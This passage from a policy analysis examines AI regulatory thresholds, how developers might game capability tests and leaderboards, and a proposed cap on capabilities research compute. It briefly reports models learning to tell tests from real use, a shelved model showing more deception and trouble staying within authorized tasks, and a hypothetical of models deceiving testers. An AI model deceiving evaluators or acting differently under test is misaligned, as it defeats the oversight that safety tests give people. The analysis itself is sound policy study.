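The last row offers the best test. A cluster below a new threshold of 10^25 would be hard to interpret, because the EU has had a threshold there since before California's law. But developers would no longer have an incentive to trim runs to stay below 10^26, and any that had been doing so could go slightly above it. The test would fail if other states still had a threshold at 10^26. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) reports that New York and Illinois have adopted frameworks inspired by SB 53.

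Comparing training runs before and after the figure became public is less useful, because no known run had come near 10^26 FLOP by then. Chinese developers are a poor comparison group, even though many are beyond California's reach, because American export controls limit their compute. A better comparison is with compute levels where no rule begins, such as 3 × 10^25 or 3 × 10^26 FLOP, much as economists checked that banks did not bunch at $20 billion. Researchers would also need to measure inference compute, since a developer can use it to replace training compute.

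Training plans would be the most direct evidence. If a company planned a run of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP and reduced it after its lawyers reviewed the plan, the documents would show why. Such documents might emerge in litigation, but an employee who disclosed them might not be protected, because SB 53's whistleblower rules cover reports of serious danger or violations of the law, and staying below the threshold is legal.

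No public evidence so far shows that any developer kept a model below 10^26 FLOP to avoid SB 53. The evidence from Anthropic favors drift, but it comes from one company and doesn't include figures for individual models or explain how the company chose the size of its training runs. SB 53 does not require developers to report the compute of models below the threshold, so the state has no routine way to fill these gaps.

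## Capability and risk thresholds when the tests decide what a developer may do

If training compute is an increasingly weak guide to what an AI model can do, regulators can try to measure danger more directly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Newsom requested, advised lawmakers to plan for replacing the measure behind a threshold as well as changing its value. A capability threshold is defined by something a model can do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, while a risk threshold is defined by a probability or amount of harm. The developer usually runs the tests or makes the estimates itself, as banks do with their internal models, and the results affect what it may do next.

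### A test, a trigger level and a safeguard

Most capability thresholds today are in policies AI companies wrote for themselves. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) describes these policies as conditional red lines, which specify the abilities that oblige a company to strengthen its safeguards. Painter is policy director of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

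The 2025 text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* shows the mechanism most plainly. Anthropic could release a model if it was far enough below the threshold, or if it had passed the threshold but Anthropic had put the required safeguards in place and checked that the model did not need stronger ones. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised that September, work similarly. The table gives each company's trigger for models that could help with biological and similar weapons.

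| Company | Trigger level | Required before release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2025) | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons | Defenses against persistent misuse, and protection of the model's weights from most thieves |
| OpenAI | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm |
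| Google DeepMind | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | A review that finds the remaining risk acceptable |

OpenAI's comparison with 2021 includes gains that build up over several models. If testers instead compared each new model with the best tools already available, every model might add only a little to its predecessor's ability. The industry could then reach a dangerous level of ability in small steps without any one model reaching the trigger.

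To test whether a model has a dangerous ability in biology, a company might ask people without training in the field to plan laboratory work, some with the model's help and some without, and have experts grade the plans. Testers often use a version of the model without safeguards, because a thief or a determined user might remove them. The result is still only a proxy for what the model can do in practice. METR's *Notes* reports that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard coding test. According to the International AI Safety Report by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so tests can miss dangerous abilities.

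Companies have sometimes acted on inconclusive test results. Bengio and colleagues write that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.

### Forecasting when a model will reach a trigger

Safeguards can take months to build, so a company needs warning that an AI model will soon reach a trigger, which a capability-scaling model can provide. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, required new tests whenever a model's effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) rose fourfold. Anthropic also aimed to set its test triggers early enough that a model would need another sixfold increase in effective compute to become dangerous.

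If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency doubles every nine months, as in the older estimates, effective compute rises about tenfold a year and a sixfold buffer lasts about nine months. But a new training technique that adds as much ability as a tenfold increase in compute would use up the buffer at once. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one of its limitations that relevant abilities may change suddenly with scale.

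A capability forecast based on pre-training would have missed the gains that came when companies began to use reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that predicted text about equally well after pre-training. On a capability index, o3 scored 149 and GPT-4o scored 127, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

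A trend fitted to the whole industry can also be wrong for individual companies. nostalgebraist (2024) points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on LessWrong, that OpenAI's scores on Epoch AI's capability index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, but Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Whether progress appears to speed up also depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models on three measures but not on a fourth, WeirdML V2, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A company that relied on WeirdML V2 would have seen no reason to expect its models to reach a trigger sooner.

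METR's own tests are also running into limits. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to automating AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

### The 2026 acceleration in pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how well a model, before any later training, predicts text it has not seen. At each token, the model gives a probability p to the token that comes next. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −ln p. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69.

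In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the log-perplexity of 13 of the company's models, starting with GPT-3.5, on text from its codebase that it had kept out of training. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most of the methods used to build modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict data.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures in METR's analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

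Suppose a company planned its safeguards around a forecast, and in February 2026 it expected a dangerous ability to appear once loss had fallen by another 0.1. The old trend would have given it four and a half years to prepare, but at the new rate it had less than eight months.

Commentators disagree about the cause. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the fast rate is partly a one-time recovery and may not continue. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). The post doubts this but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of text for the measurement and may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text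 into tokens.

No rule limited pretraining loss during this period, so developers had no threshold to respond to. If the acceleration is real, it is technical drift, and it would have made a forecast fitted to data from 2022 to 2025 inaccurate even if every developer had reported its results honestly.

Loss and ability also changed pace at different times. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later training. When loss began to fall quickly in 2026, the capability indexes showed no matching change in pace. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. An analyst who relied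 on loss alone would have underestimated progress in 2024 and might have overestimated it in 2026.

### What a limit on loss would encourage

Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor their models better. Developers would then be setting limits with a measure he also uses for forecasting: he expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70.

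Loss per token depends on how a model divides text, so the measure would need a better definition first. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 84, but one divides it into 120 tokens and the other into 150. Their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.56. A developer could therefore stay above a limit of 0.68 by switching to longer tokens. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this option.

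Other methods would be harder to rule out. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that, but they might struggle to decide whether an unusual choice of training data was gaming. The choice of data has a large effect in any case. For this reason, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, used ability tests instead of loss on a fixed text to compare models trained on data from different years.

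A developer could also obey the limit and improve its models in other ways. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, accepts in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is useful for forecasting a model's strength but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. According to Lorica, Anthropic expects that a limit would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that they could use the wait to find better ways to train. The limit would then weaken the relation between loss and ability, as Lucas's argument predicts.

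Larsen and colleagues think existing pre-trained models may already be good enough for later training to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They still favor a limit on loss, because it would slow progress somewhat and companies could add other measures later. The acceleration makes loss less reliable for predicting dates, which a limit on loss doesn't require. But such a limit needs loss to have a stable relation to danger, and o3's large gain over GPT-4o at a similar loss is strong evidence that it doesn't.

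### Gaming a public leaderboard

The best evidence of gaming comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see two anonymous models' answers to the same question and vote for the better one. Companies want to do well in the ranking based on these votes because it brings publicity and customers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined about 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025.

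"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that a few companies could test several versions of a model privately on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. Choosing the best of many noisy scores raises the published result even if all the versions are equally good. If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score among 27 equally good models will be about 20 points too high on average.

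To check whether this happened in practice, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model under different names. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

Companies also received unequal shares of the Arena's data. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30 percent. The researchers trained one model on different mixtures of data to measure how much Arena data helps. Raising the Arena share from zero to 70 percent increased the model's win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 percent on a test built from Arena questions. Its score on a general-knowledge test did not improve, so the training had mainly taught it to do well on the Arena.

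Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a competitor of the companies they criticized. The Arena's operators disputed the researchers' simulations and replied that new votes after a model's release soon correct an inflated score. This is a good answer to the concern about choosing the best version, but a weaker one to the concern about training on Arena data, which would raise a model's score in new votes too.

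At a danger threshold, a company would benefit from a low score. It could test a model with several sets of instructions and tools and report the weakest result, or make little effort to draw out the model's abilities. With the same random error of 10 points, the lowest of ten scores would be about 15 points too low on average. A regulator could prevent this by requiring companies to report every test they run and having someone else repeat the important ones.

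### Intended responses

A company can also lower a model's score by making the model less dangerous. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model to limit misuse. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so the removal reduced the improvement by about a sixth.

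The model lost some of the ability itself, so this is not threshold gaming. But Moonshot released the weights in November (Raschka 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*), so users can try to train the missing knowledge back in. The 81 percent score may therefore understate what a determined attacker could do with the model.

The removal would also distort a capability-scaling model. An analyst who included Kimi K3.1 Pro in the data would conclude that its level of compute gives a hacking score of 81 percent, but a developer that trained a similar model without removing any data might reach 90.5 percent. To predict the effect of a rule that encourages or discourages such filtering, the analyst needs to represent the developer's choice of data separately from compute.

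Companies respond to tests of behavior as well as ability. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but shelved it in September because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the problems included more deception and difficulty staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI gave up at least some revenue and publicity by waiting, so the tests evidently affected its decision.

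When a developer releases only the models that pass its tests, outsiders see a selected sample. Suppose it trains ten models. The first deceives testers in 1 percent of trials, the second in 2 percent, and so on up to 10 percent, and the developer releases only those at 5 percent or less. The released models average 3 percent, compared with 5.5 percent for all ten. A researcher who studied only the released models would underestimate how often training produces deception, and might conclude that the tests were unnecessary.

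Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safeguards can keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). During the pause, the selection problem is worse because fewer people outside the company can test its strongest models.

### When a company changes its own threshold

A company that wrote its own policy can rewrite it as a model approaches the threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic was about to apply ASL-3, the second of its safeguard levels then in use, for the first time. Its security standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers it was meant to stop. Eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic broadened the exclusion to sophisticated insiders in general. An outsider who knew only that the company had met its standard would not have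 known about the change.

In February 2025, OpenAI said its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Its revised framework, published that April, lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce any adjustment and keep its own safeguards more protective. This is understandable, since one company's restraint achieves less when a similar model is available elsewhere. But it makes OpenAI's safeguards depend partly on what its competitors do, and a forecast based on OpenAI's own models would leave that out.

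Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Its original policy had tied each capability level to safeguards the company had to put in place. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* reports that the company admitted capability thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous" than expected. Models had come close to the thresholds, but tests could not establish whether they had crossed them. Anthropic (2026) also said that governments had been slow to act and that a single company could hardly meet the strictest requirements without help.

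GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it will not follow. It adds that the value of the change depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react. Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 8, when the current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect. Anthropic's August risk report lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

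Changes of this kind do not always weaken a policy. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programs, and split its threshold for automated AI research into two levels. But a company that revises a trigger after seeing a model's test results can always find a technical-sounding reason, which may even be correct. A stronger commitment would fix the trigger and the test before training starts and apply any revision only to later models.

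If a threshold can be moved, the relation between a model's abilities and the safeguards required for it may also not hold. An analyst could correctly forecast that a model will reach a certain ability next year but be wrong that stronger safeguards will follow.

### Risk thresholds

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, give the example of a risk threshold under which the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points. They consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds because a risk threshold specifies directly how much risk is too much. A capability threshold leaves that judgment implicit in the choice of test and trigger.

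Risk is much harder to estimate, however. Aviation regulators can require that a catastrophic failure be less likely than one in a billion per flight hour because engineers have long records of how parts fail. AI developers have few serious incidents to learn from. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then base their decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. Anthropic's August report expresses its main conclusions in words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely", which would be difficult to compare with a numerical limit.

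More recently, Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) tried to supply the numbers in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, which presents nine risk models for different kinds of cyberattack. Each risk model divides an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage. Experts, and language models acting as experts, judged how these quantities would change with an AI model's scores on two hacking tests. A simulation then combined the estimates and their uncertainty.

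A model with separate parts is more useful for policy than a single line fitted from test scores to harm, because an analyst can change one part and leave the others alone. But a rule that strengthens one company's safeguards can also change the number of attackers, so estimates made before the rule may be wrong even if the experts judged the technology perfectly. The analyst also needs to know which safeguards were in place when the data were collected.

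### Incident rates that depend on safeguards

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can misuse an AI system depends on its developer's safeguards. Incident records therefore describe a model and its safeguards together.

Suppose people make 1,000 attempts to use a model for a serious attack. The safeguards stop 900 of them, and one of the remaining 100 succeeds. A regulator sees 1 success per 1,000 attempts and decides to require safeguards only for models with at least 5 successes per 1,000. The developer then removes the safeguards, which cost money and sometimes block harmless requests. All 1,000 attempts now reach the model, 1 percent of them still succeed, and the rate rises to 10 per 1,000.

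| | Safeguards in place | Safeguards removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Attempts that get through | 100 | 1,000 |
| Success rate among those | 1% | 1% |
| Successful attacks | 1 | 10 |

The developer has broken no rule and reported nothing false, and the model is the same. The rate of 1 per 1,000 depended on the developer's choice to use safeguards as well as on the model, but the regulator treated it as a property of the model alone. The rule then changed that choice. If the regulator reclassifies the model using the new data, the safeguards will return, the rate will fall to 1 per 1,000, and the model will qualify for the exemption again.

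The increase depends on whom the safeguards were stopping and how many people try once they are gone. If the safeguards mainly blocked unskilled people, who would have succeeded half as often as those who got through, removing the safeguards would produce 5.5 successes instead of 10. If news of the removal doubles the number of attempts, and 1 percent of them succeed, there will be 20 successes.

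A regulator can avoid this mistake by applying the trigger to the model without its safeguards, as many capability tests do. The model in the example would then count as 10 per 1,000 and would need safeguards. The regulator would use the lower figure only to judge whether those safeguards were good enough.

That requires a separate estimate of how many attempts the safeguards stop. Companies can make one by attacking their own systems. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system that looks for ways past the company's filters. Anthropic also runs bug bounties, which pay outside researchers for finding such weaknesses, and it compared the system with what they found between April and September 2026. Such an estimate can become outdated quickly, because attackers look for new methods when the old ones fail. If safeguards that stopped 90 percent of attempts come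 to stop only 80 percent, twice as many succeed, even though the model has become no more capable.

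## A proposed cap on research compute and the delay it is predicted to buy

Most of the limits described so far apply to one AI model or one chip at a time. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, proposed a limit on the share of a company's computing power that goes into making its models more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems take over AI research and produce better systems that do the research even faster. Nobody has observed AI research under such a cap, so any estimate has to assume something about how companies would respond.

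### Audited accounts and a cap

The first part of the proposal is an audited account of how a company uses its chips. The company would log every computing job, including who ran it, on which chips and for how long. Staff and AI classifiers would then separate capabilities research from everything else. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every plan for slowing AI needs such accounts, because a company could otherwise do restricted work on chips that nobody monitors.

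The second part moves compute from capabilities research to other uses. Larsen and Dean illustrate it with a cap of 20 percent.

| Use of compute | Without a cap | With a 20% cap |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Answers to customers that the company later trains on | 2% | 1% |
| Other answers to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
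| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows count toward the cap, and together they fall from 66 to 20 percent.

Larsen and Dean count any work that improves capabilities toward the cap, even if it also improves safety. Otherwise a company could justify a great deal of capabilities research by its benefits for safety. But a project that serves both purposes would use up as much of the allowance as one that only improves capabilities, so a company in a race might drop the mixed project.

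An earlier plan from the same group, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), avoided most of this sorting. It suggested that companies use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research, which would leave 5 percent for everything else. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from their safety research. Auditors would not need to decide whether a project was really about safety, because few companies would do valuable capabilities research where competitors could read it.

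### What the one-year estimate depends on

Larsen and Dean call their estimate rough and say they are not very confident in any detail of the proposal. They also think a year's delay is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to set up something more durable. They state two inputs, the level of the cap and its starting date. A simplified growth model, which is not theirs, shows what else affects the delay.

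Let C be the compute a company spends each month on capabilities research and training, and S the efficiency of its methods. Its stock of capability grows by C × S a month. The methods improve at a monthly rate of

c × C^a / S^b,

where c is research productivity, a measures how strongly research depends on compute, and b measures how much harder each further improvement is to find. If a cap divides C by k and total compute stays fixed, progress eventually slows by a factor of

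N = k^((a + b) / (1 + b)).

If a is 1, progress slows by the full factor k. If a is smaller, the company makes up for some of the missing compute with better methods, but a high b limits how far it can do so.

A cut from 66 to 15 percent divides C by 4.4. With the invented values a = 0.5 and b = 1, N is 4.4^0.75, or about 3. Six months of progress then takes 18 months, a delay of one year. The table changes one assumption at a time. It leaves out the first months after the cut, when progress would be even slower.

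| Assumption | Slowdown | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 15% cap | 3.0 times | 12 months |
| 10% cap | 4.1 times | 19 months |
| 20% cap | 2.4 times | 9 months |
| 15% cap, research depends more on compute (a = 0.8) | 3.8 times | 17 months |
| 15% cap, research productivity c doubles | 2.1 times | 7 months |

The delay is also proportional to the time the same progress would have taken without the cap. If that time were two years instead of six months, the delay in the first row would be four years. A cap therefore causes the shortest delay when progress is already fastest.

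There may be no intelligence explosion for a cap to delay. In GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli simulated AI research with fixed compute and human labor and found self-sustaining acceleration in 49 percent of runs. The largest source of uncertainty was how fast research becomes more efficient, and a cap would give companies a stronger reason to improve that efficiency.

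### How companies and competitors could change the result

A company with less compute for research would cancel its least promising experiments first. Its output per unit of compute would rise even if it discovered nothing new. This is a simple case of the Lucas critique, because a productivity estimate from years of plentiful compute includes many experiments that a capped company would not run.

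Productivity is also rising without a cap. Anthropic's policy defines a threshold at which AI doubles the pace of progress compared with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The company stated in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets a METR investigation of the company as showing that it already has. This rise in productivity is technical drift, and it would shorten the delay from a cap set using older data.

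A cap could make research less productive because some new methods help only in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with an invented technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. A capped company that trained smaller models would lose part of such gains. Davidson expects this effect to slow an intelligence explosion only slightly, but he assumed fixed compute, whereas the cap would suddenly cut it to less than a quarter of its previous level.

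Because the cap limits a share, the permitted amount grows with the company's total compute. At the 4.1-fold yearly growth in AI compute that Kumar and Manning expect, 15 percent of the larger total would equal the original 66 percent amount after about 13 months. If capability simply followed research compute, this would also imply a delay of about a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a similar model, in which halving the growth of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks AI can complete.

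The cap could also change total compute. A company that moved a third of its chips to serving customers might earn more and buy more chips. But it would have to buy almost seven chips for every one it could use for capabilities research, and customers might not pay enough to make that worthwhile. If its total compute only doubled each year, research compute would take about 26 months to regain its old level. A company that knew when the cap would start could also run its largest experiments before then.

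Epoch AI estimates that AI chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were operating at the end of 2025, and that leading AI companies used less than half of them. A cap on those companies alone would not stop the remaining chips from being used for capabilities research.

Competitors abroad might speed up or slow down. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States could slow down without falling behind China because it has about nine times as much AI compute. If American companies used 15 percent of their compute for capabilities research and Chinese companies used 66 percent, the American companies would still be using twice as much. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while American companies could not. Lifland and colleagues add that slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies would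 have weaker models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal.

The August plan would partly address these uncertainties by letting the government adjust the required shares as measured capabilities changed. A regulator could tighten the rule if progress was faster than forecast, whatever the cause. But this would give companies a reason to score low on the capability tests. Lifland and colleagues suggest keeping some of the tests private to make this harder.

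### How accurate an audit could be

In the website version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen argue that their basic accounting method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a binding cap would give companies a strong incentive to get around it. They think additional audit measures could hold the error to about 6 percent even with that incentive.

The predicted delay depends heavily on what the 6 percent applies to. If it is a share of the company's total compute, a company that reports 15 percent could be using 21 percent, and the delay in the simplified model falls from 12 months to 8. If it is 6 percent of the capabilities figure, the true share is at most about 16 percent and the delay hardly changes. The 6 percent is itself a projection, since nobody has yet carried out these audits under a binding cap.

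Companies could relabel capabilities research, move it to computing that the accounts don't cover, or dispute where its boundary lies. Dean and Larsen warn that some of this can happen without explicit deception. Many employees may each classify an ambiguous project in whichever way is convenient, much as German loan officers may have left out unfavorable impressions of borrowers. Dean and Larsen concede that they cannot define capabilities research precisely, but they consider this tolerable as long as work classified as something else cannot improve capabilities much.

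In each report, the company would describe perhaps 30 projects from outside capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of the compute in that category were mislabeled, a sample of 30 would have about a 4 percent chance of missing all of it. Someone would still have to recognize a mislabeled project from its description, which is hardest when the boundary of capabilities research is in dispute.

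Dean and Larsen also want misreporting to carry a penalty. They suggest that companies first include the figures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, and later in financial disclosures or reports required by stronger regulation. SB 53's penalties are small compared with the value of several months' lead in AI, so the later steps matter more.

### Why delaying a training run for six weeks gains so little

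On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's modeling suggests this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, but thinks the true delay is slightly longer.

The number is so small because Anthropic continues its other research. In the meantime, the company can use the chips reserved for the training run for experiments, and it can apply what it learns when the run begins. Later models also benefit from those six weeks of research. The company mainly loses the help the new model would have given its researchers. If that model would have made research 6 percent faster (an invented figure), a 42-day delay would lose the company about two and a half days of progress.

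Lifland calls the unused improvements a "software overhang". They could produce a sudden jump when training resumes, and competitors could steal them in the meantime. A cap on all capabilities research would slow the discovery of new methods as well as their use, so its predicted effect is much larger.

The low estimate depends on pretraining being easy to replace for a few weeks. If much of the industry's recent progress came from pretraining, as the faster fall in OpenAI's loss since February 2026 may suggest, a delay could slow progress more than a model fitted to earlier years predicts. But a six-week delay to Anthropic's run would postpone dangerous capabilities by close to six weeks only if that run were unusually important.

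Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new leading model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that keeping to this wait throughout the transition to automated research would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's takeoff model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delay exceeds 14 days because the wait applies to every new model, but it stays small because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly less capable.

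Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the promise hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the most dangerous capabilities. Six 14-day waits would then delay progress by 84 days, even if all progress stopped during each wait. He would rather stop development altogether.

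### Caps, waiting periods and safety research

Amodei prefers to block the training or use of models that reach certain capabilities unless safety and security have improved to match. Lifland favors a cap on research compute, which does not require anyone to judge each model's risk first. Amodei's approach depends on a reliable relation between test results and danger, while the cap depends on one between research compute and progress.

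Evan Hubinger of Anthropic also advocates restricting the internal use of new models rather than capping compute. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge caps to be about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has more lasting benefits.

A different objection is that slowing capabilities research may add little to safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to compare taking compute for safety research from customers with taking it from capabilities research. In the model, if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, taking compute from customers and doing most of the safety work early lowers that chance to 51 percent without delaying any capability. The best rule Gan tested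 that also cut capabilities research lowered it by less than one additional percentage point.

Larsen and Dean's example does the reverse, giving customers most of the compute it takes from capabilities research. But Gan's regulator can delay each capability only up to a deadline and can let customers lose only a limited amount of service. His result therefore has little bearing on a cap meant to produce a long delay, or one meant mainly to give governments time to negotiate.

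Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody agrees on what pacing means in practice, and warns that policymakers may adopt a flawed version if no better one is ready. Larsen and Dean's proposal gives policymakers something specific to test. Companies could start publishing audited accounts before any cap applies, giving regulators the baseline they lacked for training runs near 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. The baseline would be less useful if companies expected a cap based on their past shares, because they could raise their research spending beforehand to get a larger allowance.

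## A worked model of a developer facing a compute threshold

A developer that keeps a training run below a compute threshold avoids the duties that apply above it, but has to reach its intended capability some other way. Whether this saves money depends on the cost of the alternative and the cost of complying with the duties. A small structural model can compare these costs and show how much a given set of duties would change the relation between training compute and capability that a regulator had fitted beforehand.

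### What it costs to stay below

Suppose a developer has decided how capable its system must be and how many answers it expects to sell. It can raise capability with more training or more inference per answer, and a tenfold increase in either can replace a tenfold increase in the other. That is the most favorable exchange rate in the studies behind Ord's formula. If T is the developer's spending on training and I is its spending on inference over the system's life, capability depends only on the product T × I.

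The cheapest way to reach a given product of training and inference spending is to spend equally on both. Spending $200 million on training and $50 million on inference costs $250 million, but spending $100 million on each gives the same product for $200 million.

Let t be the cost of a training run exactly at the threshold. Let r be the training compute the developer would have used without a rule, divided by the threshold. It planned to spend rt on training and rt on inference. If it cuts training to t, it needs r²t of inference to keep the product the same, so staying at the threshold costs an extra

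t + r²t − 2rt = t(r − 1)².

If complying with the duties costs K, the developer saves money by dropping to the threshold whenever t(r − 1)² is less than K, which means whenever

r < 1 + √(K/t).

If the threshold t is $100 million, a developer with r = 1.5 planned to spend $150 million on training and $150 million on inference. If it cuts training to the threshold, it spends $100 million on training and $225 million on inference, which is $25 million more in total. It will make this change if the duties would cost it more than $25 million.

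The assumed $100 million fits a training run at California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Heim and Koessler estimate the computing cost of such a run at about $70 million in 2024. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) cites estimates in the hundreds of millions of dollars for training programs at the 2026 frontier, where the largest runs probably exceed 10^26 FLOP.

| Compliance cost K | Developers drop to the threshold if r is below | AI models affected per year | Time for drift to shift the relation as far |
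|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1.1 | 0.6 | 5 weeks |
| $25 million | 1.5 | 2.6 | 5 months |
| $100 million | 2.0 | 4.5 | 9 months |

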